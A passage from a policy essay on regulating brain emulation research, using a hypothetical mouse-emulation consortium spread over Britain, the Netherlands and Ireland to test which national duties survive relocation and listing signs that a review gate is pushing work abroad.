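Governments can limit this risk by recognising only reviewers who apply the common minimum. The rules could assign each project to the country where most of its staff work, so that the team cannot choose where to apply. Reviewers should tell one another about refusals, since a team could otherwise keep applying until someone agreed. Each country could re-examine a few foreign approvals a year and suspend recognition of any reviewer whose decisions it could not defend.

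Countries should therefore agree on a common minimum before they adopt mutual recognition. Recognition is risky without that minimum, and the only drawback of waiting for it is delay.

### A mouse emulation spread over three countries

A hypothetical consortium shows how a gate could remain effective when a project starts to relocate. A British university uses a public grant to record a mouse's brain activity, kill the mouse and scan its brain. A Dutch company employs the modellers, owns the software and rents servers in Ireland to run the emulation.

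The animal experiment is the only step that already needs approval under British law. The laboratory, the researcher and the project each need a licence, but all three licences concern living animals. If the consortium had used private money in the United States, even this step might have avoided federal review, because the federal conditions on laboratory mice come with federal funding.

In this example, each country has since added a rule, though none of these rules exists today. The British funder's grant forbids any unreviewed run, and the university will share the map only with users who accept the same condition. Ireland requires a permit to run an emulation on servers in Ireland. The Netherlands bars its citizens, residents and companies from running an unreviewed emulation anywhere. Singapore, in the example, has no rule on emulation, and the consortium considers moving there.

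| Duty | Only the computing moves | Only the data move | Only the team moves | All three move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British animal licences | For new mice only | For new mice only | For new mice scanned in Britain | For new mice scanned in Britain |
| Irish permit | No | Yes, for runs in Ireland | Yes | No |
| Dutch duty on the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch duty on staff | Yes | Yes | Dutch citizens only | Dutch citizens only |
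| British grant condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Irish permit fails because the company can rent other servers in an afternoon. A country that relied on such a permit alone should expect most determined teams to leave. Moving the data leaves the consortium's duties unchanged, but it puts a copy where people who never signed the agreement might run it. Moving the team is slower and more expensive, and it frees only the non-Dutch staff.

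After all three have moved, several duties still formally apply, but some are much harder to enforce without Singapore's help. A Dutch prosecutor would need evidence from servers in Singapore, which would have little reason to help. The British funder can demand its money back and reject the university's next application without asking anyone in Singapore. The university can sue the Dutch company in a British court if their agreement provides for that, but it would still have to show that the run took place.

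Some of the consortium's modellers, none of them Dutch, could still resign, register a new company in Singapore and take a copy of the map. The new company would not have signed the data agreement, and it would have no grant and no Dutch managers. The university could sue the people who took the file if it could identify them. If the map had been kept on a shared platform where the modellers could analyse it but not download it, they would have had no copy to take.

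A designer can test any proposed gate the same way. The designer lists the duties, imagines moving each part of the project in turn, and checks after each move whether someone at home could still enforce at least one duty without the new host's help. If a cheap move would make that impossible, the designer should assume that a large share of projects will leave and set the gate's strictness accordingly.

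### Signs that a gate is failing

A government cannot tell whether its gate is driving work abroad unless it knows how much work there was to begin with. The Nuffield Council recommends that British institutions, including companies, log every neural organoid project. It also wants funders and regulators to explore collecting this information nationally, but found no obvious organisation to do it and no legal power to make anyone contribute. Emulation is a much smaller field, and a funder could count its projects in a few weeks and should do so before the gate takes effect.

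| Sign | Who could see it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Applications fall while mouse emulation grows abroad | Review office, funders | Foreign groups have better data |
| Laboratories register whole-brain scans, but nobody applies to run them | Scan registry | Scientists want the maps for anatomy |
| Home researchers publish with foreign partners who did the restricted run | Journal editors, funders | The partner has better computers |
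| Several models stop just short of a tenth of the brain | Data host | The scientific question concerns one region |
| Most applicants use the same foreign reviewer | Governments that share decisions | That reviewer is quicker or knows the field better |
| A company opens a foreign subsidiary soon after a refusal | Investors, auditors, tax authorities | Lower taxes or local customers |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so a regulator needs a comparison. Fly emulation could provide one, because the gate would not cover it. If a country's share of mouse emulation falls while its share of fly emulation holds steady, the gate is a likely cause. But if some scientists switched from mice to flies to avoid review, the comparison would overstate how many projects left the country. A few interviews with the teams involved would help show which projects moved and which switched to flies.

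A lack of applications is the sign that officials are most likely to misread. For years, Panama's ethics committee received no proposals for stem cell trials while the number of clinics selling the treatments grew. A review office that receives no applications should therefore ask scanning facilities, data hosts and funders what they have seen before it concludes that nobody is running emulations.

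A private team that had its own map and published nothing would show none of these signs, so the government would depend on confidential reports from the team's staff. The number of reports is hard to interpret, since a rise may mean more violations or more trust in the reporting system. But if specialists say in private that they know of unreviewed runs and nobody has reported one, the reporting system has failed. The government should then find out what people are afraid of before it makes the gate stricter.
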